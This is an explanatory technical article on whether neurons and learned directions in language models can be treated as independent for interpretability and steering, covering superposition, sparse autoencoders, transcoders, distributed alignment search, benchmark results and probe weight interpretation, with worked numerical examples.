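# Treating neurons and directions as independent in interpretability and steering: when it works and what it misses

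## What it means to treat neurons or directions as independent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent, and steering changes them while the network runs in order to change the output. In a language model of moderate size, one layer produces several thousand numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers rarely work with them all at once. They look for the one number that tracks a topic, or the one weighted combination that represents a sentiment, and then read, adjust or delete it as if the rest of the layer would stay the same. This assumes some kind of independence, but "independence" can mean at least four different claims, and a method can depend on one of them while its users check another.

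### Activations, units and what people do to them

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one token position, and a neuron is one entry of that vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it helps to distinguish two kinds of entry. MLP neurons are the inner entries of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network within each layer, and each one passes separately through a nonlinear function. Residual-stream dimensions are the entries of the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and adds its result to.

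The difference matters because a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately makes the axes special, which gives features some reason to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and contrasts such layers with word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, which have no special axes. Multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix and undoing the multiplication in the next set of weights gives a model that behaves identically but has completely different coordinates. Nearly the same argument applies to the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect its 512th entry to mean anything on its own.

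A direction is a unit vector in activation space, usually a weighted mix of many neurons. The reading of an activation h along a direction v is the dot product v·h. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers commonly use a linear model, in which the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

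Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. A probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Researchers therefore also intervene on the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. The vector usually comes from the difference between positive and negative examples of a concept, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average.

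A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies many candidate directions at once. It rewrites an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the common form that Zhao gives, an encoder computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − bₑ) + cₑ), where the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as â = W_d z + b_d. The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Training minimises

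‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on average, so the first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second rewards using few features.

The covariance matrix Σ records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together over a dataset. Its entry for neurons i and j is the average of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ). A method treats neurons separately if it uses only the diagonal of Σ, and jointly if it also uses the off-diagonal entries.

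### Four assumptions

1. Independence: the neurons are statistically independent, so the value of one carries no information about the value of another.
2. Orthogonality: the directions for different concepts are at right angles, so moving along one leaves the readings along the others alone.
3. Additivity: the effect on the output of changing two units together is the sum of the effects of changing each by itself.
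4. One unit per concept: each concept occupies a single neuron or, in the weaker version, a single direction.

Independence depends on the data that pass through the network. Orthogonality depends only on geometry, whatever the data. Additivity depends on everything the network computes after the layer being studied. Three networks with two neurons each are enough to show that these properties have little to do with one another.

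| Network | Independence | Orthogonality | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ are separate coin flips (0 or 1); the concepts lie along the two axes; the output is h₁ × h₂ | holds | holds | fails |
| h₂ always equals h₁; the concepts lie along the two axes; the output is h₁ + h₂ | fails | holds | holds |
| h₁ and h₂ are separate coin flips; the concepts lie along (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2; the output is h₁ + h₂ | holds | fails | holds |

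Each network satisfies two of the three assumptions and breaks the other one, so no two of the assumptions together imply the third.

The table covers independence between neurons and orthogonality between concept directions, but readings along orthogonal concept directions can also depend on each other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) proves that a linear classifier's prediction can depend on a concept such as "stripes" even when its weight vector is orthogonal to the concept's direction, and that the prediction can be independent of the concept when the two are not orthogonal. To illustrate the first result, suppose activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. A reading of 0.9 on one axis forces every other reading to lie between about −0.44 and 0.44, so the readings depend on each other even though the axes are orthogonal and the readings have zero covariance.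 The example is relevant to transformers because they rescale activations to roughly constant length before each block.

Readings along two directions can also be independent when the directions are not orthogonal. The covariance between the readings along u and v is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, whereas orthogonality means that uᵀv = 0. For example, take u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart, and let the two neurons have variances 1 and 2 and covariance −1. Then uᵀΣv = (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, so the readings are uncorrelated, and if the activations are Gaussian, they are also independent. Zero covariance and orthogonality are equivalent for every pair of directions only when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that all neurons have the same variance and no two are correlated.

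Real activations are far from independent. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a given layer adds to the residual stream of a Llama model, collected over 4,096 tokens, are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 principal components, the mutually orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so either most individual neurons hardly vary or they vary together. The second is much more likely because the residual stream's axes are so arbitrary. Rotating the axes is enough to create correlation. For example, if two independent neurons have variances of 4 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces a correlation of 0.6. Activations are even more concentrated on narrower text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that in layer 7 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019,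 14 principal components account for 90% of the variance on prompts with temporal terms, and 33 do so on prompts with geographical terms.

Many methods assume independence anyway, some of them openly. The steering method in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) fits one map per neuron to save compute and memory, and the paper lists joint distributions as future work. The assumption is less visible in SAEs, where the sparsity penalty is a plain sum over tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the learned features are independent from one token to the next, an odd assumption for language. There is also some evidence of a practical drawback when the data fill only part of the space. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the activations with the lowest effective dimension,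 including all the attention outputs, are associated with the most dead features (dictionary entries that never activate). However, this is a correlation across layers of one model.

The single-unit assumption differs somewhat from the other three because its two versions fail for different reasons. Suppose a network stores two features along two neuron axes, and we rotate both features by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, so "one neuron per concept" is false. But the feature directions are still at right angles, so rotating them back recovers both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to warn against inferring too much from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The weaker version, one direction per concept, still holds after the rotation. It fails when a concept needs several dimensions,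 as the months of the year seem to. Researchers have found the months arranged in a circle inside language models, and a circle needs two dimensions.

### Measuring whether effects add

Additivity is the easiest of the four to test directly, because it needs only four runs of the network. Let g be the measured output, for instance the probability that a model refuses a request. The interaction of two units is

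g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

Suppose the refusal probability is 0.10 with neither of two steering vectors, 0.30 with only the first, 0.25 with only the second, and 0.80 with both. The separate effects are 0.20 and 0.15, so adding them to the baseline of 0.10 predicts 0.45 with both vectors. The interaction is the difference between the actual 0.80 and this prediction, or 0.35. For ablation, the interaction is the same whether "both" means both kept or both removed, because switching between the two only reorders the terms in the calculation.

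The sign of the interaction depends on how the two units combine. If the output needs both units, like a logical AND, the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is +1. If either unit is enough, as with redundant components, the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is −1. Removing either unit alone then has no effect.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, use this quantity for pairs of SAE features and generalise it to larger groups. They measure each pair's interaction on a given background, meaning a given set of other features left in place, and the value can change with the background. They also show that effects are guaranteed to add if the rest of the network, from the edited layer to the measured output, acts as an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) on the activations that occur in the experiment.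 An SAE's decoder is linear, so the contributions of two features to the activation always add, but their effects on the output may not, because everything after that layer is nonlinear.

The same two interventions can be additive or strongly interacting, depending on the choice of g. Suppose a model's logit for some answer (the score that a final function turns into a probability) is −4 at baseline, −2 after intervening on either unit alone, and 0 after intervening on both. On the logit scale, the interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. For a yes-or-no answer, these logits correspond to probabilities of about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which give an interaction of 0.28.

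### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. Gao and colleagues start their criticism of steering theory from this limit, arguing that even logically unrelated concepts must interfere with each other once there are too many of them.

Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons, along directions that are not orthogonal. The idea has older roots in compressed sensing and neuroscience, but the current picture comes from experiments by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. They generated artificial features that are usually zero, compressed them into a narrower layer, h = Wx, and trained the network to recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With a linear decoder, the network kept only as many features as the layer had dimensions. With the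 ReLU and sparse enough features, it stored more, often in regular geometric arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

The triangle is small enough to work through by hand, and Shi and colleagues give its exact behaviour. Put three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Every pair of feature directions has dot product −½. Adding 1 along only feature 1 therefore raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and also lowers the readings of features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each.

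If the activation was zero beforehand, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and returns 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. This works at any positive strength, so three features fit into two dimensions without error as long as only one is active. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, and the ReLU returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. When all three are present at strength 1, the vectors sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

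Sparsity makes collisions rare. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. At 30%, they coincide on more than a fifth of inputs. This estimate depends heavily on independence. If features 1 and 2 still each appear on 1% of inputs, but always together, they collide on 1% of inputs, about 33 times the earlier rate for all collisions. Features that co-occur are therefore the bad case for this arrangement, and an average over independent features leaves out co-occurrence.

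In this example, when steering adds a feature, the ReLU removes the side effect only on features that are absent. If feature 2 is present at strength 1, adding feature 1 cuts feature 2's reading to 0.5, and the ReLU does not correct this. Subtracting is worse because it can create false positives. If all three features are absent, steering by −1 along feature 1 raises the readings of features 2 and 3 to +0.5, and the ReLU lets them through.

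A joint method, which uses all three directions, can choose which of the other features a push changes, but it can't raise feature 1 without lowering at least one of them. This is because the three directions sum to zero, so the three readings always do too. For example, moving at right angles to w₂ leaves feature 2 unchanged, but raising feature 1 by 1 this way lowers feature 3 by 1 instead of 0.5. That choice may be very useful if feature 3 is irrelevant to the task.

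Superposition also makes features harder to read with linear probes. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent on-off features stored in opposite directions on a single line. As the features get rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of each, while the best linear decoder never recovers more than half. A feature can therefore score poorly on a linear probe even though the network stores it and can decode it well.

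### When features are correlated

In the triangle example, overlap is interference that a nonlinearity has to remove. This view is right for independent features, which most of the 2022 experiments used. *Toy Models of Superposition* also tested some correlated features, and the geometry changed. The trained networks placed co-occurring features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, two correlated features merged into one direction, (a + b)/√2, and the network no longer represented the difference between them. Features that never appear together pointed in opposite directions, where they interfere least.

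Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that for realistic data the overlap can be useful. For example, if two features always take the same value f and are stored in one dimension with w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, the activation is √2·f and the reading of feature 1 is f, the correct value. Half of that reading comes from feature 1 itself and half from its overlap with feature 2, so removing the "interference" would reduce the reading to f/2.

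Whether overlap helps in this way depends on whether a few principal components capture most of the features' covariance. In the 2022 experiments, correlated features switched on together but took unrelated values, so the difference between them still varied a lot, and a shared direction lost that information. Prieto and colleagues instead trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. With a narrow layer of 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, restored them. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they occur with, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

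This is still a one-layer network trained on lists of words, so its results may not carry over to real models, and Elhage and colleagues were similarly cautious about their own toy results. But clusters of related features and circles of months do appear in language models, and the older account had trouble explaining them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference, where features share space because they rarely occur together, and structural interference, where they share it because they are related. When steering a model, a side effect of incidental interference is probably worth removing. But if pushing "December" also raises "Christmas", the overlap may be part of how the network stores both words, and forcing the two directions apart would then remove some of the signal along with the side effect.

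## Choosing the units: neurons, learned directions or sparse autoencoder features

Before measuring anything, an investigator has to choose a coordinate system, meaning the list of units to read, copy or delete. This choice matters more for a method that handles one unit at a time, which can only move along the chosen axes, than for a joint method, which can combine the units into any direction. If the network stores a variable at an angle to those axes, no single unit corresponds to it, and testing units one at a time can make a correct hypothesis about the network look false.

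### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two neurons. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true". This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we think that the network keeps the two inputs as separate variables, with x₁ in the first neuron and x₂ in the second. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests this:

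1. Run the network on a base input, here (0, 1). The activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input, here (1, 1). The activation is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, so the answer is "true".
3. Run the base input again, but replace h₁ with its value from the source run, 0.60.
4. Compare the new output with the prediction. If h₁ holds x₁, the network should now behave as if the input were (1, 1) and answer "true". The actual output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false".

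The hypothesis describes the network correctly, even though it fails for these units. The direction (0.94, 0.34) has a reading of 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Copying the source reading into the base run, instead of copying h₁, changes the base activation to (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". Every such test succeeds with this direction for x₁ and the perpendicular one for x₂.

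The covariance matrix would not have shown this problem. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, h₁ and h₂ have equal variance and zero covariance, even though these neurons are the wrong units.

Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the prediction. This accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pairs. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a method that has found nothing scores perfectly on pairs where the swap should leave the output unchanged. The paper therefore uses separate test sets for those pairs and for pairs where the swap should change the variable, though its main accuracies average over both.

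### Learned masks and learned rotations

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compare two ways of choosing what to copy. A learned mask keeps the given axes and selects some of them. The new value of unit i is

(1 − mᵢ)·hᵢ(base) + mᵢ·hᵢ(source),

where mᵢ is 1 for the units to copy and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts the whole mask at once, so the selection takes combined effects into account. But each unit still moves completely or not at all.

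Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the axes themselves. It looks for k directions at right angles to each other, the columns of a matrix R, and sets the activation to

h(base) + RRᵀ(h(source) − h(base)).

This copies the readings along those k directions and leaves everything at right angles to them alone. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, the network's weights stay fixed during training while gradient descent adjusts R until the patched network gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. Because k can be larger than 1, DAS can also handle a concept that fills a plane. In the original version, the investigator has to find a good k by trial and error. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns a mask over the rotated dimensions, which combines the two approaches.

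DAS has far more freedom than a mask to fit its training examples. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a mask has 4,096 learned entries, while a DAS subspace with 16 directions has 65,536.

### What MIB found

One of MIB's tests concerns the carry in addition. To compute 17 + 25, a network might use an internal variable that is 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. For 30 + 47, that variable is 0. If an investigator has found the right units, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Other tests target the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question, or the continent of a city. The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and keeps only examples that the model answers correctly.

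The table shows some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on plain dimensions | Mask on principal components | Mask on SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, science questions, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
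| Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the best average on every variable except the carry in Gemma-2, where all methods were at chance. Masks on SAE features never averaged higher than masks on plain dimensions, and masks on principal components did so only for the answer position in science questions, by one to three points. Such small gaps mean little because the scores come from single training runs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which reuses these tasks, repeated its own experiment three times at one site and found a spread of ±0.9 points.

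The comparison between DAS and the masks also doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the axes. Both use the causal hypothesis in training, but a mask uses it only to select among existing units, whereas DAS uses it to build the units. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a skyline, or a target for unsupervised coordinate systems. The comparison between SAE features and plain dimensions is fairer because the same kind of mask selects from both.

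Plain dimensions work well here, which is a bit surprising because on most of these tasks they are residual-stream dimensions, whose axes are nearly arbitrary. A likely reason is that a mask can select from thousands of dimensions, which was not possible in the two-neuron network. It can select those that change a lot with the target variable and little with other variables, and moving most of the variable may be enough to flip the model's answer.

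Unsupervised coordinates can still help, even though SAEs did poorly. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and local directions, and then applies the same kind of mask. This method consistently beat the unsupervised baselines in MIB's multiple-choice and city tasks, and was often competitive with the supervised methods.

### How far to trust a learned subspace

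A shared task in 2025 invited researchers to improve on MIB's scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the part on causal variables. The team added nonlinear functions to DAS during training. On Llama-3.1, its simpler variant raised average accuracy from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. On the carry, it scored 53, against 54 for ordinary DAS.

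Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may learn to compute the variable itself, even if the network never does. Probes have long had the same problem. The simpler variant did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gain doesn't seem to require much extra flexibility. This doesn't rule the problem out, though.

Ordinary DAS can mislead too. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare it with copying the whole state, which involves no training and so shows what the network itself does. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a movie review and must continue it with "terrible" or "great". At the last state before the output, copying a single direction learned by DAS moved the log odds of the answer three times as far as copying the whole state.

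A part can exceed the whole in this way because the rest pushes in the opposite direction. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the gradient of the log odds. For small changes, the effect of copying everything is w·Δ, and it splits exactly into two parts:

w·Δ = w·RRᵀΔ + w·(Δ − RRᵀΔ).

If the effect of the whole state is 1 and the learned direction contributes 3, the remainder contributes −2. The direction's larger effect is not evidence that it isolates the concept better. The effects are additive to first order here, but looking at one part alone is still misleading. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions that exclude the opposing remainder. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

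This criticism doesn't apply directly to DAS's lead over copying the whole vector in MIB. Tanyel and Ayvaz study cases where the predicted answer is the source run's own answer, so copying the whole vector is the right reference. In many of MIB's tests, the predicted answer is different. For example, if we copy only the correct choice's position from a source question where it comes third, the model should give the third letter from the base question. Copying the whole vector can fail because it may also carry over the source's letter, so a subspace can legitimately do better. Accuracy measures only which answer the model ranks first, so it can hide an exaggerated effect.

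### The case for MLP neurons

MIB's results are weak evidence about MLP neurons, because its plain dimensions come from the residual stream or, in one task, from attention heads. The MLP's nonlinear function favours the neuron axes, and recent work suggests this matters a lot in practice.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They score each unit by its estimated influence on this preference, keep the top-scoring units, set the others to their average values and check whether the preference remains. They also ablate only the top-scoring units, which should eliminate the preference.

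Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, even though only a matrix separates the two sets of units. The output is the sum of all aᵢwᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the corresponding column of the matrix. Each column usually spreads over thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit can need thousands of them to preserve the contribution of a single neuron.

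With a better method of estimating influence, the neuron circuits were also about as small as circuits of SAE features. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Sometimes a single neuron has a large effect. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

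Searching for directions can also help identify neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used DAS to find subspaces involved in addition, then looked for neurons whose output weights point into them. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1 8B, and the model also uses them for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

Much recent interpretability work replaces MLP neurons with transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) find that many of these features are copies of single neurons. They count a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

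In the late layers of Gemma 3, such copies make up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They are active much more often than other features, so they account for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations, respectively. Similar patterns appear across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, though copies are much rarer in early layers.

The neuron copies also seem to account for most of the transcoder's similarity to the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input, using the cosine similarity between their matrices of derivatives. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and the neuron copies alone both score about 0.3, while all the other features together score about 0.05. However, this test covers only small changes, and a feature could still matter under a large intervention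 such as ablation.

Transcoders still reconstruct the layer's output more accurately and represent very specific concepts better. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responds most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single neurons almost never do. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons in layer 22 that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. At their highest activations, neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they are harder to interpret over their full range.

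### Groups of neurons

If a behaviour depends on several neurons, it makes sense to treat the group as the unit. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, search for such groups without specifying any behaviour in advance. They run Llama-3.1 8B on ten million prompts, record the most influential neurons for each prompt and connect neurons that appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm then splits this network into communities. The method uses relations between neurons to form the units but keeps the original neuron axes.

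One community consists of six neurons in six different layers and makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they kept these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Removing any one of the six has little effect, so testing neurons one by one would probably have missed the group.

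Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. To pass, a community had to account for the contribution of at least one layer, not for the whole prediction. Many of the communities handle common phrases or suppress a particular word. The method only covers the last token of each prompt and can miss groups, so the true share could be higher than 10.3%. But for most prompts, there is no evidence yet that a small group of neurons is the right unit.

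### Do learned features survive retraining?

One clear advantage of neurons over learned features is that neurons are part of the network, whereas a learned dictionary depends partly on the random seed used to train it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their seeds. In most configurations, more than half of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately.

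How consistently SAEs learn the same features across training runs depends on their design. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an overlap between runs as low as 30% for standard SAEs. Their TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of active features per token, are more consistent on language-model activations. After matching the features of two runs as closely as possible, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between the paired directions.

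Similar directions don't guarantee similar interventions, however, because the features may be active on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablates a feature from one SAE, then its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compares how the two ablations change the model's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 pairs passed, compared with almost none in the controls.

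The reason for many failures is visible at the layer where the ablation takes place. There, the same kind of error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how well their activation strengths match across tokens and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions agree closely, with c = 0.95, and the features are equally strong, but ρ is only 0.80. The error is then 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs that looked like strong matches failed.

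The second SAE may have split the original feature into several parts, in which case ablating those parts together should work better than ablating one match. Li tried replacing the single match with a set of up to eight features, and with a weighted combination of all features in the second SAE. In the most favourable setting, 1,790 pairs passed with single matches, 1,795 with the set of up to eight and 1,852 with the weighted combination. In the least favourable setting, the numbers were 304, 304 and 345.

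So the joint replacement hardly helps, and splitting can't explain most of the failures. Language models may behave differently, and Li fitted the replacements to the edited layer rather than to the final output. Still, an investigator who wants to ablate an SAE feature should probably first check whether a second SAE gives the same result. Most of the time goes into training the second SAE, since comparing two features at the edited layer takes about 0.01 seconds. That comparison correctly predicted the outcome for roughly 99% of pairs.

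## Reading a concept: ranking neurons singly or training a joint probe

Researchers may want to detect a concept, or to learn which neurons change with it so they can steer or ablate them later. They often use the same vector for both purposes. But a probe trained on all neurons together is usually better for detecting the concept, while averages taken one neuron at a time are usually better for finding which neurons change with it.

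### Three ways to rank neurons

The simplest method averages each neuron's activation over the words that have the concept and over the words that don't, then ranks neurons by the size of the difference. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this ranking Probeless because it involves no training. Each neuron's score depends only on its own activations, which is also true if we score neurons by their accuracy as one-neuron classifiers or by intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of words where the neuron is strongly active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. It is one of six methods that Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compare in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*.

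A linear probe uses all the neurons at once. It predicts the concept from w·h + b, and training chooses the weights to minimise

−Σ log P(correct label | h) + λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖².

The λ₁ term sets most weights to zero, leaving only a few neurons. The λ₂ term tends to spread weight over groups of correlated neurons. Researchers then rank the neurons by absolute weight.

A Gaussian probe instead describes the activations of each class by a multivariate Gaussian, which has a mean vector and a covariance matrix, and checks which class fits a new activation best. The Gaussian for a subset of neurons needs no retraining, because we can simply delete the other neurons' entries from the mean and the covariance. This makes a greedy search practical:

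1. Evaluate the probe on each neuron alone and keep the best one.
2. Evaluate it on every pair that contains this neuron, and keep the best partner.
3. Continue in the same way, adding one neuron at a time.

A full ranking of 768 neurons takes about 295,000 evaluations. With a linear probe, each of them would need a new training run.

### A useful neuron that carries no signal

Suppose neuron 1 carries a signal s plus noise n, and neuron 2 carries the same noise alone:

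h₁ = s + n, h₂ = n.

The signal is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, equally often, so its variance is 1. The noise is independent of the signal and has variance 4. Neuron 1 then has variance 5, and its correlation with the signal is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Neuron 2's correlation with the signal is 0. If the noise isGaussian, a classifier that uses only neuron 1 is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only neuron 2 is right 50% of the time.

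The difference h₁ − h₂ equals the signal s exactly, so a linear probe with weights (1, −1) makes no errors. Ranking neurons singly puts neuron 2 at the bottom, so keeping only the top-ranked neurons discards a neuron the probe needs for perfect accuracy.

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which describes a hypothetical recording with two channels. One records brain activity plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance. In a language model, the disturbance is everything else that affects neuron 1's activation, including other concepts.

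The greedy Gaussian search does find neuron 2, since it tests each candidate together with the neurons it has already chosen, but it can still miss the best pair. If we add a third neuron that carries s plus its own independent noise of variance 1, the search picks that neuron first because it gives 84% accuracy alone. Its best partner is neuron 1, which raises the accuracy to 87%, although neurons 1 and 2 together would have given 100%. The search reaches 100% only at the third step, when it adds neuron 2. Finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, as Antverg and Belinkov point out, so any practical ranking of a large layer is an approximation.

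### Filter and pattern

Only neuron 1 changes when the concept appears, but the probe gives neurons 1 and 2 equal absolute weights. Neuron 2 has a large weight because subtracting it cancels the noise. Equal weights therefore don't show that the concept involves both neurons equally. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

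They distinguish two vectors. The filter w is the weight vector that best reads the signal. The pattern a is the direction in which activations move when the signal changes. We can compute the pattern from the filter. Let ŝ = w·h be the probe's reading, with all means subtracted, and look for the vector a such that

h = aŝ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging eliminates the remainder, so the average of hŝ equals a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = hᵀw, the average of hŝ is also the average of hhᵀw, which is Σw. Therefore

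a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

In the example, Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The variance of the reading is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly leaves out neuron 2.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between a single neuron and the probe's reading. If we use the true labels instead of the reading, we get a vector proportional to the class-mean difference Δμ, which is (2, 0) here. For Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard probe, the pattern and Δμ match exactly. Its weights are Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, where Σ_W is the average covariance within the two classes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the result, which follows from Σ = Σ_W + p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ, where p is the share of examples with the concept:

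ΣΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + p(1 − p)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ.

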